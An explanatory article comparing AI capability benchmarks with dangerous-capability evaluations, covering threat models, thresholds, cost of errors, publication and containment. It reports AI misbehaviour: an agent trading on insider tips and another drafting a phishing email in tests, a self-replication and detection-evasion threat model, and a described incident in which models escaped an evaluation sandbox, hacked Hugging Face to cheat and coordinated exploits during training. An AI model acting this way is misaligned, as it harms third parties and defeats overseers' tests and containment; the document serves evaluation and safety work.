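# Dangerous-capability evaluations and standard capability benchmarks

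## What benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run under stated conditions to compare models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a pathogen. The two can use identical tasks, but researchers use benchmarks mainly to see which model is better and whether the field is improving. Developers and governments use dangerous-capability evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to train, keep or release.

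LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from 2024, has been used as both a capability benchmark and a dangerous-capability evaluation. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first benchmark for AI systems doing practical biological research, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. They built it to help people develop better research tools. Later in 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on part of LAB-Bench, using questions from the public repository. In their joint report, US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI (2024), say the aim was to understand how someone could misuse the model's biological skills.

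Without tools, Claude scored well below human experts on every part except the questions about tables. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. That skill is useful to biologists, but it gives a safety institute reason to investigate further, because the model could give the same help to someone working on a weapon. The American institute preferred LAB-Bench to textbook-style tests because models already matched experts on many of those, so small gains in score revealed little about risk. However, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that LAB-Bench wasn't designed to measure risky biology.

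GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers can't be found with a simple internet search, is a general benchmark that doesn't target a particular harm. Cybench was both a general benchmark and a dangerous-capability evaluation from the start. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected its 40 hacking puzzles partly to help policymakers and developers quantify cyber risk, and partly to explore penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. The American institute also used Cybench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

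### The terms

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of capability from philosophy: a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". Performance is what the model actually produces in a given test, which can easily differ from what it is capable of. A model that refuses to write malware, or that fails because nobody gave it a terminal, may still have the capability.

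Propensity, as distinct from capability, is what a model tends to do with the abilities it has. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes two demonstrations, the first about capability and the second about propensity. In the first, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told an agent (a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a scam email, but it never finished setting up the account to send it from. In the second, Apollo Research, another testing organisation, put an agent in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and made clear to it that insider trading is illegal. A simulated colleague then gave it an inside tip while the company was in trouble, and the agent traded on the tip 70% of the time.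 This result is about propensity because any competent trading program can buy a share.

A threat model is a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. CeSIA's *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an AI-safety textbook, gives an example in which the threat is the model itself, which exploits security flaws to gain computing power, copies itself onto other machines and evades detection. Evaluators can design a test for each step. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. For instance, a developer might commit to tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

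Testers cannot let a model attack a real bank, so they use a proxy task, a safe and repeatable stand-in for the harmful one. Cybench's tasks come from "capture the flag" contests, in which security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string. In one task, the agent receives the files of a small web server that asks for several one-time passwords. The files leak a username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker skip the one-time passwords. An agent that exploits both weaknesses obtains the string and scores 1; any other outcome scores 0. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best models of mid-2024, working without hints, solved no task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues consider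 well-chosen contest puzzles good proxies, but concede that a puzzle usually tests one skill, while a real intrusion may require several in sequence.

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The one that US AISI and UK AISI used runs in a loop. It sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with its reasoning and a proposed action, and the harness carries out that action in a sealed-off computer environment and adds the output to the next message. The loop continues until the model finishes or runs out of time. Changing the harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard set-up with one that offered a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse. Improving the harness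 is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

A test is saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Several parts of LAB-Bench were approaching saturation when Laurent and colleagues wrote its successor. They dropped the multiple-choice format and made models find the relevant paper or read a sequence from a file. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of task.

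### How benchmarks developed

Benchmarks grew out of shared datasets. CeSIA's account starts with MNIST, a 1998 collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Its makers centred every digit, scaled it to the same size, and used different people's handwriting for the training and test images. Two laboratories that scored 95% and 98% on MNIST could therefore compare their results directly. Each time models mastered a test, researchers wrote a harder one. ImageNet followed in 2009 with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Language tests followed from 2018, starting with GLUE for language understanding, then MMLU in 2020 for 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA in 2023.

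Benchmarking was competitive from early on. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how a benchmark reduces performance to a single score, the top scorer counts as the state of the art, and public leaderboards reward reaching that position. This competition suits a field that wants its systems to improve, but it gives researchers little reason to write questions about dangers such as nerve agents, and common benchmarks contain hardly any. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in a group of common benchmarks, including MMLU, by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. It found 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of input, such as images and text, but only 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on CBRN weapons, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. MMLU was not designed to cover these dangers, so the count is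 not a criticism of it, but developers worried about them had to look elsewhere for tests.

### How dangerous-capability evaluation developed

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for a separate kind of test. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, reasoned that developers do not choose everything a general-purpose model learns, so training could produce skill at deception or weapons design that nobody had asked for. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable damage to the political order.

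They proposed two sorts of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations would establish whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations whether it had the propensity to. For the former they listed nine abilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model, and whether someone is testing it)
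- self-proliferation (escaping its environment, earning money and running copies of itself)

They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, even though an attacker would need those too. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it applies its abilities in ways people did not intend. Developers test capability separately so that they can assess the worst case even when they cannot be sure of a model's propensities or its users' intentions.

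The results were meant to inform decisions. A worrying result could delay or stop a training run, hold back a release, trigger tighter security, or oblige the developer to inform outsiders. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted a portfolio of tests that covered as many plausible threat models as possible and included tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that testers could see a model approaching a dangerous level. They wanted testers to try to bring out hidden abilities through prompting or further training, and to study the model both with and without tools. Eventually, testers would also have to rule out that a model was deliberately appearing safe to pass.

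Secrecy matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, unlike for MNIST, whose results people could trust because the data was public. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a bad actor could train a model on a published set of dangerous tasks, and that a developer who trained on it, even by accident, would make the test useless as an indicator of risk. They suggested keeping some tests private. UK AISI likewise keeps the details of its methods confidential.

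ARC Evals, as METR was then called, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI's testers had examined whether GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations or buy certain chemicals. In 2023, developers also began writing such tests into their policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, traces the spread of these policies, which it calls Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. In them, a company says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and 12 companies published or updated theirs in 2025. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards once a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could open up unprecedented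 new routes, OpenAI is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a higher standard. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues find little outside checking of whether companies keep them. The commitments have still affected releases. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

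### The forms an evaluation takes

Question sets are the form of evaluation that takes the fewest resources. UK AISI describes them as broad but shallow, a first measurement that helps testers decide what to examine more closely. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, it found that language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Agent tasks, such as METR's phishing exercise or a Cybench puzzle, test whether a model can carry out a plan, which written answers can't show.

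In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model looking for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this lets them follow up on whatever they notice, but the results are less consistent. Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model can use, and that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

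Human uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm itself. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already have. UK AISI likens its trials to randomised controlled trials in medicine. People who resemble the users of concern, such as novices, attempt a task with AI, and researchers measure the uplift. This requires a comparison group working without AI. When UK AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits assessed in 2023 whether language models would help a novice mount a cyberattack, they had no such group and relied on experts' judgements of the models' output, so their conclusion that models might help with a limited number of tasks is tentative.

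Some dangerous-capability evaluations are technically benchmarks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an unreleased model on two sets of questions about practical laboratory work, one in virology and one in molecular biology. It then plotted the virology accuracy of this and other models against release date, much like a leaderboard. Anthropic cites the same virology test when discussing biological risk, reporting that Claude went from below the level of world-class experts to comfortably above it within a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes benchmarks in its list of safety evaluations to run before release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). At least one developer, xAI, has defined its risk thresholds as scores on public benchmarks.

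Benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations differ more in how they are used than in format. CeSIA treats a benchmark as a single measuring instrument and an evaluation as a whole safety assessment, which starts from what could go wrong and may include benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* draws a sharper distinction, because ordinary benchmarks describe how well a model performs while safety benchmarks assess its potential for harm. But the paper also notes that the ability that makes a model good at tutoring chemistry is the same one that facilitates harm. A safety team can use a chemistry question from an ordinary benchmark without changing it.

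Bengio and colleagues define benchmarks and model evaluations together as standardised tests of how a system performs on specific tasks. In their account, "harmful capability evaluations" differ only in testing for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to aid a cyberattack. They add that companies and governments rely partly on such tests to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. However, the American and British institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet told readers not to take their results as an indication of whether the model was safe or fit to release.

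## Comparing systems versus deciding whether a danger line is crossed

### Working backwards from a threat

In the 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Daniel Filan asked Barnes, METR's co-founder and head of research, what distinguishes an evaluation from a benchmark. She answered that her team starts from a specific threat model and tries to build the experiment that gives the most information about it, whereas people who make a generic benchmark may have no particular question in mind or may want to measure some abstract ability. She added that the word itself wasn't very important to her.

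She described how evaluators get from a harm in the world to a task that a computer can score. They begin with a story of how something very bad might happen, such as a model copying itself onto other machines and continuing to run there, and work out what the model would have to do along the way. A large model needs a lot of computing power, so it might have to find a criminal group that will rent it servers while the government tries to prevent this. Evaluators have to replace this with a proxy task, which loses some features of the real activity. The most faithful version might be a single task that takes several weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to run. One long task gives a noisy result, so they also want many shorter, cheaper ones. Eventually they might turn the hardest steps into a quick set of questions that test, for example, whether the model can recognise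 the right next move.

A set of questions like that looks much like a benchmark, but its makers arrived at it differently. Barnes would be happy to directly measure the one skill that models lack, but she thinks it is hard to know which skill that is. Researchers who start with material they can scrape from the internet or have people label quickly tend to end up with tasks that models master before they can do the real work. Human exams have a similar weakness. A medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but Barnes considers it a much worse predictor for a model.

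Barnes also said that a benchmark is usually just a dataset, while METR thinks in terms of a protocol. Testers first run the model on practice tasks and fix any failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run it on a separate set of tasks and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. She gave the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but is impossible in a data centre because another system takes the program for a bot. People can fail for irrelevant reasons too. METR wanted a task on which a model's success would call for serious precautions, and considered one that involves making another AI system run more efficiently, as a top engineer might in a day. A research engineer from Anthropic who tried it scored zero because they spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work.

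Barnes's "usually" is needed because some benchmarks are meant to inform decisions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built Cybench partly to inform policymakers. But even a test designed for policy use may not settle the question a particular official faces. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) therefore put the decision before the threat model. In their worked example, someone must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and fears that it could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure.

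Gekker and colleagues narrow the problem in steps. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one country, so a country without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. The developers in question already work at the infrastructure, so they can program and know the systems. An AI system that taught them to program or researched the target from outside would add little. They lack the skill to move from one computer to others inside the network while running malicious code, so Gekker and colleagues choose to test for this capability. As a possible threshold, they suggest code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Testers could run the code against the security products that the infrastructure uses.

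The threat model also determines how to score a task. Gekker and colleagues favour scoring whether a model completes the whole task if the threat is an AI system that attacks on its own. If the threat is a person who gets stuck and asks for help, testers should give the model credit for each step, because one that solves only some of them may already be dangerous.

### Ranking people and certifying them

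The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew a similar distinction in educational testing in the early 1960s. During the Second World War, he had tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing their scores with those of earlier trainees. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), by the testing specialist James Popham, explains that this suited the armed forces because they had a limited number of places and wanted the best applicants. Glaser later worked on teaching materials that their designers revised until nearly every student learned the lesson. Comparing students was then of no use to a teacher, because almost all of them scored close to full marks.

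Glaser proposed instead to compare a student's performance with a description of the skill. According to Glass's *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he and David Klaus introduced the term "criterion-referenced" in a 1962 book chapter. The better-known source is Glaser's 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, "Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes". He wrote there that criterion-referenced measures "depend upon an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures "depend upon a relative standard", as quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg's *Limited aspects of reality* (2013).

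Popham illustrates this with a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the test words correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list, which is a criterion-referenced reading. The same score might put the student ahead of 98% of other students or only 30%, depending on how well the others spell, which is a norm-referenced reading. Popham argues that, strictly, these terms describe how someone interprets a score and should not be applied to the test itself. A school district can use one mathematics test in both ways.

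If one AI model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test and another solves 40%, the first is probably the better hacker. That ranking doesn't establish whether either could break into a power company's network, since both might be able to, or neither.

A test that ranks people needs questions that some people get right and others get wrong. Fulcher and Svalberg consider this variation in scores largely irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test, since a whole class may succeed if the teaching has worked. Woodson disagrees in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, arguing that this position judges questions by statistics from a sample. The objection matters for AI because evaluators may accept a danger test that every existing model fails, but they need some reason to think that a more capable model would pass it.

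Glaser's definition caused some confusion. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds two ideas in the 1963 article, an absolute standard and a detailed description of what the person can do, and notes that later researchers gave them different weight. Fulcher and Svalberg trace the pass mark to another writer, Robert Mager, and think it distracted the field from describing the skill. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs both a threat model, which describes the ability that matters, and a capability threshold, which is the pass mark.

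Pass marks are hard to justify. Glass describes an experiment in which eight judges set the standard for the same 180-question professional exam by two respectable methods. They expected a minimally competent person to answer 69% of the questions correctly under one method and 46% under the other. On Glass's rough assumptions about the spread of scores, 7% of candidates would pass under the higher standard and 63% under the lower one. He compares minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", a concept toxicologists gave up because no poison has a dose that kills nearly all animals when a slightly smaller one would kill none.

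A model's danger presumably also rises by degrees, so the 10% threshold in Gekker and colleagues' example is a choice. They want experts to agree on the threshold during test design, so that nobody argues about it once the results are in. This prevents a developer from moving the line to suit its model, but it doesn't make the line less arbitrary. Glass would often rather do without pass marks, which is possible for a school that can report scores and adjust its teaching. But a developer with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and without an explicit threshold it will apply an unstated one.

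### What a mistake costs

Part of the arbitrariness goes away if the decision-maker considers how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a developer must choose whether to act against a possibly dangerous model, for example by delaying its release. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let c_FP be the loss from acting against a safe model (a false alarm), and c_FN the loss from failing to act against a dangerous one (a missed danger). For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

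The expected costs are then:

- acting: (1 − *p*) × c_FP
- not acting: *p* × c_FN

Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × c_FP is less than *p* × c_FN. Adding *p* × c_FP to both sides shows that this happens when c_FP is less than *p* × (c_FP + c_FN). So the developer should act when:

***p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 99), and the developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. For example, if 100 models each have a 2% chance of being dangerous and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, delaying all of them produces 98 false alarms on average, for a loss of 98. Releasing all of them lets through two dangerous models on average, for a loss of 198. Delaying them is better even though nearly every delay is unnecessary. If the chance were 1%, both policies would have an average loss of 99.

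In ordinary model comparison, wrongly ranking model A above model B is about as bad as wrongly ranking B above A. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives 50%, so a researcher can favour whichever model is more likely to be better. The developer in the example needs to be more than 99% confident that the model is safe before releasing it without further precautions. The developer can't get that probability from a test score alone, because it also depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to get the same score.

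When people certify workers, some mistakes are also worse than others. Fulcher and Svalberg mention that designers of language tests for air traffic controllers try to minimise the number of people who pass without being competent.

The rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which nobody can measure precisely. Glass discusses a similar scheme for setting a school's pass mark, in which someone must weigh the harm of passing a student who later drops out of college against the harm of failing one who would have graduated. He objects that this only postpones the arbitrary step, because the weights are still a matter of judgement and people would choose different ones. The same is true for AI, but the formula shows how much the disagreement matters. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2%, and if it is 200 times as bad, the threshold is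 about 0.5%. People who held these two views would agree that a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous calls for action, but would disagree about a model with a 1% chance.

The formula also assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If a safeguard prevents only half of the expected harm, the 1% threshold rises to about 2%. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that is too strict deprives people of useful models and may also lead decision-makers to distrust it when a real danger appears. That loss of trust belongs in c_FP, though it is hard to quantify. Other things being equal, closer monitoring is justified at a lower probability of danger than cancelling the model, because it does less harm if the alarm is false.

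### Whether to publish the tasks

Public tasks let another team check a benchmark result, but they can also end up in a model's training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking task in which a model had to extract a secret string from a file. Before running anything, the model wrote out a command and its expected output, which was correct. It then submitted the string and passed. The model had evidently seen the task in training, so its success was poor evidence that it could hack. Some developers may also train for a test on purpose. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggested this as a possible explanation if every model scores 95%.

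Contamination spoils a test for both uses, but publishing a dangerous-capability test can also do harm directly. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Publishing the finished benchmark would reveal working ways to break into real systems.

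People who work on AI safety also disagree about whether to publish tests of *general* capability. Critics point out that benchmarks have long been one of the main ways machine-learning researchers improve their models. Researchers try different methods and keep the ones that raise the score. A developer could use a benchmark of a model's skill at AI research to find where its model falls short, but critics find it unclear which legislator or official would use the result.

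Supporters answer that governments need measurable thresholds to regulate AI, and that a public score can persuade people who think AI is a passing fad. They add that developers already have plenty of internal benchmarks, so another public test would hardly speed them up but would give outsiders information they couldn't otherwise get. On this view, a test of a model's skill at AI research is especially valuable, because a model that can improve other models could make many dangers arrive sooner.

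The two sides disagree less about tests for bioweapons or cybercrime, since a respectable developer has little commercial reason to chase a high score on them. Some critics still worry about less scrupulous developers, and about ordinary biology and chemistry tasks that any company would want its model to do well on. Neither side has measured how much a published test speeds up development, so both argue mostly from their experience of the field.

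Publication therefore seems least likely to speed up commercial development in the areas where the tasks themselves are most hazardous. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores and methods and keep the dangerous tasks private. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and the limitations of their tests for auditors to check them, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. The drawback is that most outsiders then have to trust the auditors, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark.

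### Containing the test

Keeping the tasks secret does not protect an evaluation if the model escapes the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done this during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. According to CSIS's summary of the company's preliminary account, the models found a route out of their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

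A mistake in setting up a question-and-answer benchmark usually invalidates the score. A hacking evaluation gives a model tools and a reason to attack something, so a mistake can harm people outside the test. Running such a test is therefore risky, and the same rule about false alarms and missed dangers applies to the decision to run it.

CSIS also cites a timeline of earlier warnings. Weeks before the attack, OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks to models in training, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. Because this happened during training, a developer that contains models only during dangerous-capability evaluations would have missed it. How tightly a developer contains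 a model should depend on what the model can do and which tools it has, not on whether the exercise is called a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. Gekker and colleagues point out that real attackers have internet access. A model in a sealed environment can't look anything up, so it might fail there and still succeed outside. CSIS accepts this loss and argues that safe tests should not try to reproduce real networks or advanced laboratories perfectly. At least one developer seems to be less cautious. When Canal mentioned the cost of buying unpublished flaws, a frontier AI company told him that its model could simply search the open internet for new ones. Such a test would be very realistic, but every success would expose a flaw in somebody's working system.

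The incident also weakens the case for waiting until just before release to test a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing, so outsiders should examine models earlier. Outside testers often can't. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and they depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who design the containment.

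### Ngo's four criteria

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that people build safety evaluations because something must be done and an evaluation is something. Ngo, an AI researcher, presents this as a concern rather than a firm conclusion. He judges a proposed evaluation by four criteria, and says that he often sees proposals that fail all of them:

1. **Scientific rigour.** Researchers can measure the thing in a laboratory, with a design so simple that onlookers can see that nobody arranged the result.
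2. **Signal across scales.** The test registers large improvements over a wide range, where a single pass mark is informative only while models are close to it.
3. **Clearly worrying capabilities.** The test covers abilities that many people fear, such as hacking or deception.
4. **Useful responses.** The evaluators know what action a result should lead to.

MMLU, the general academic benchmark, does well on rigour, since anyone can mark multiple-choice answers. It fails the last two criteria, because few people fear a model that does well in academic exams, and nobody has to act on a high score. Cybench does better. Its scoring is just as simple, its tasks vary widely in difficulty, and many people worry about hacking. But it meets the fourth criterion only if a developer or government has agreed on a response to a particular score. Such an agreement needn't change the tasks, so this criterion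 concerns the institution that uses the test.

Unlike MMLU, Gekker and colleagues' infrastructure example begins with a decision and targets an obvious danger, but the evaluators have to choose a network, a set of security products and a success rate of 10%. Ngo warns that each arbitrary choice gives testers another way to get the result they want. His demand for simplicity is in tension with Barnes's approach, since her most faithful test is a task that lasts several weeks and involves a great many such choices. A simple test is easier to trust, but it may measure something that has little to do with the threat. Evaluators could reduce the problem by committing to their choices before seeing any results and by running simple and realistic tests side by side.

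The criterion about worrying capabilities combines two considerations that can conflict. Ngo marks down tests of automated AI research because, he says, they alarm only people who already believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and even those people don't think the ability is necessary for the risk. That is a good reason to doubt that such a test will persuade a sceptical politician, but a weaker reason for a developer's own safety team to skip it, since Shevlane and colleagues included AI development among their nine dangerous abilities. Ngo advises evaluators to aim for either insight or persuasion, because a test designed for both may well achieve neither.

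He also expects demonstrations, model releases and "warning shots" to prompt more action than evaluations do. Several companies did add biological safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests. But at OpenAI, the early signs of trouble in training led to little more than a patch, while the Hugging Face breach brought public calls for earlier testing and better containment. A visible incident may well be more persuasive than a score. However, dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to let people act before an incident, and for a threat such as an engineered pathogen, a warning shot could itself be a disaster.

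### Benchmarks that drive decisions

Benchmarks can drive decisions too. A company may buy the model with the best coding score, and a developer may hold back a new model that does worse than its predecessor. CSIS wants government agencies that buy frontier systems to require recurring evaluations, incident reports and audit logs, so a purchase can involve safety as well as quality.

The objection is right that people may act on the results of both kinds of test, but the decisions they make differ. A company choosing between two coding assistants wants to know which is better, loses about as much by wrongly picking either, and can usually switch later. A hospital buying a model to read scans needs to know whether the model is good enough, whatever its rivals can do, and a missed tumour may do far more harm than an unnecessary second look. The hospital's decision has the same structure as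 a safety institute's, although nobody involved is worried about a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, when xAI uses a public benchmark score as a risk threshold, it is treating the benchmark as a dangerous-capability evaluation and should hold it to that standard.

Many benchmarks would need more work before they could be used to decide whether a model has crossed a danger line. Several teams have measured models' hacking ability with puzzles from CSAW, a long-running student competition. Gekker and colleagues found that some of these puzzles have little to do with security. One requires finding a path through a maze, and another a route through a tree of coded values. Such tasks are reasonable for comparing models' general computer science ability. In a safety decision, however, they could raise a harmless model's score, or raise the average of a model that fails at the few tasks an attacker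 would care about.

What makes a test good therefore depends on the decision that people will base on it:

| | To compare models | To decide whether a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | An ability that researchers want to compare or improve | A decision, followed by a threat model, a critical capability and a threshold |
| **Reading of the score** | Relative: which model does better | Absolute: whether the model has reached the threshold |
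| **Difficulty** | Tasks that separate current models | Tasks at the threshold, and some below it that show a model getting closer |
| **Cost of mistakes** | Similar in both directions | Usually much higher for a missed danger than for a false alarm |
| **Realism** | Helpful, but less important than a fair comparison | As close to the threat model as safe testing allows |
| **Scoring** | One clear rule for every model | A rule that fits the threat, such as credit for single steps when the fear is help to a human attacker |
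| **Training data** | No test tasks in it, so that the ranking is fair | No test tasks in it, so that success shows real ability |
| **Openness** | Public tasks and code that anyone can rerun | Public methods and limitations, with hazardous tasks open only to auditors |
| **Conduct** | The same stated conditions for every model | A full protocol that removes irrelevant failures, with secure containment and monitoring |
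| **Response** | An updated ranking, or a choice between models | An action that the decision-maker agreed to before the test |

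## Whether a test should show signs of life at the start

A new test shows signs of life when current models score low but clearly above zero. Researchers seem to need this from a benchmark, because a test on which every model scores zero can't rank models or show that a new method is an improvement. A dangerous-capability evaluation can be useful even when every model scores zero, because it is meant to show whether any model has reached a dangerous level, and the answer may well be no.

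Published advice agrees that a benchmark should start out hard, but differs on whether models should get any questions right at first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start at an accuracy of 0.1% to 10%. It considers a benchmark already dead if the top model starts at 80%, because that leaves too little room for improvement. But it also cites Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Press suggests questions so hard that models would score zero at the start and still score zero after becoming three times as good.

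Beth Barnes of METR told Filan that METR writes its danger-threshold tasks ("red line" and "yellow line") to mark when precautions are due, not to see how today's models are doing.

### Why ranking needs scores above zero

*More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews in which people working in research, product development and policy all valued benchmarks as relative measures of progress. Researchers compared new methods with old ones, and developers looked for the mistake when a score fell. One interviewee said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. A benchmark can't be used in these ways if the old and new methods both score zero.

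A simple statistical model shows how much a test loses near the floor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use it to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Applied to a single task, it gives the probability *p* that an AI model succeeds:

***p* = σ(α(C − D))**

C is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model 4.6 units below it succeeds 1% of the time. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to the score on a whole benchmark, where α reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty.

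Suppose a tester knows D and α and wants to estimate C from a model's successes and failures. Statisticians call the amount that one attempt contributes its information. To find it, they square the rate at which *p* changes with C and divide by the variance of the result. The rate of change is α*p*(1 − *p*) and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so:

**information = α²*p*(1 − *p*)**

With α = 1, a task that the model solves half the time has an information of 0.25. A task it solves 1% of the time has an information of about 0.01, so the tester needs about 25 such tasks to learn as much. A task it solves 99% of the time is just as uninformative, which is why saturation also makes a ranking unreliable.

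For example, two models whose abilities are one unit apart might each attempt 100 tasks. If the weaker model solves 50 on average, the stronger one solves about 73, and the weaker model will almost never score higher by chance. If the tasks are so hard that the weaker model solves only one on average, the stronger one solves about 2.7, and the weaker model will tie or win about 27% of the time. On still harder tasks, both would score zero. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

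Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question gives a score of about 25%. With 100 questions, luck often moves a guesser's score by four points or more, so a score of 29% is not yet a sign of life.

The same formula explains why a threshold test should be hard. Tasks give the most information about abilities close to their own difficulty, so testing whether a model has reached the danger line requires tasks at that line. Today's models may fail all of them. If the tester has got the models to do their best, those failures are still evidence that the models are below the line, because a model exactly at the line would fail ten independent tasks in a row only about once in 1,000 times. But the failures don't show how far below the line a model is.

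The formula treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model could therefore be well below the danger threshold in general but above it in the one skill an attacker needs.

Ho and colleagues also found that the formula probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models do well, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. This error could be serious in a danger test, because an evaluator who overestimates the difficulty will think that models are further from passing than they are.

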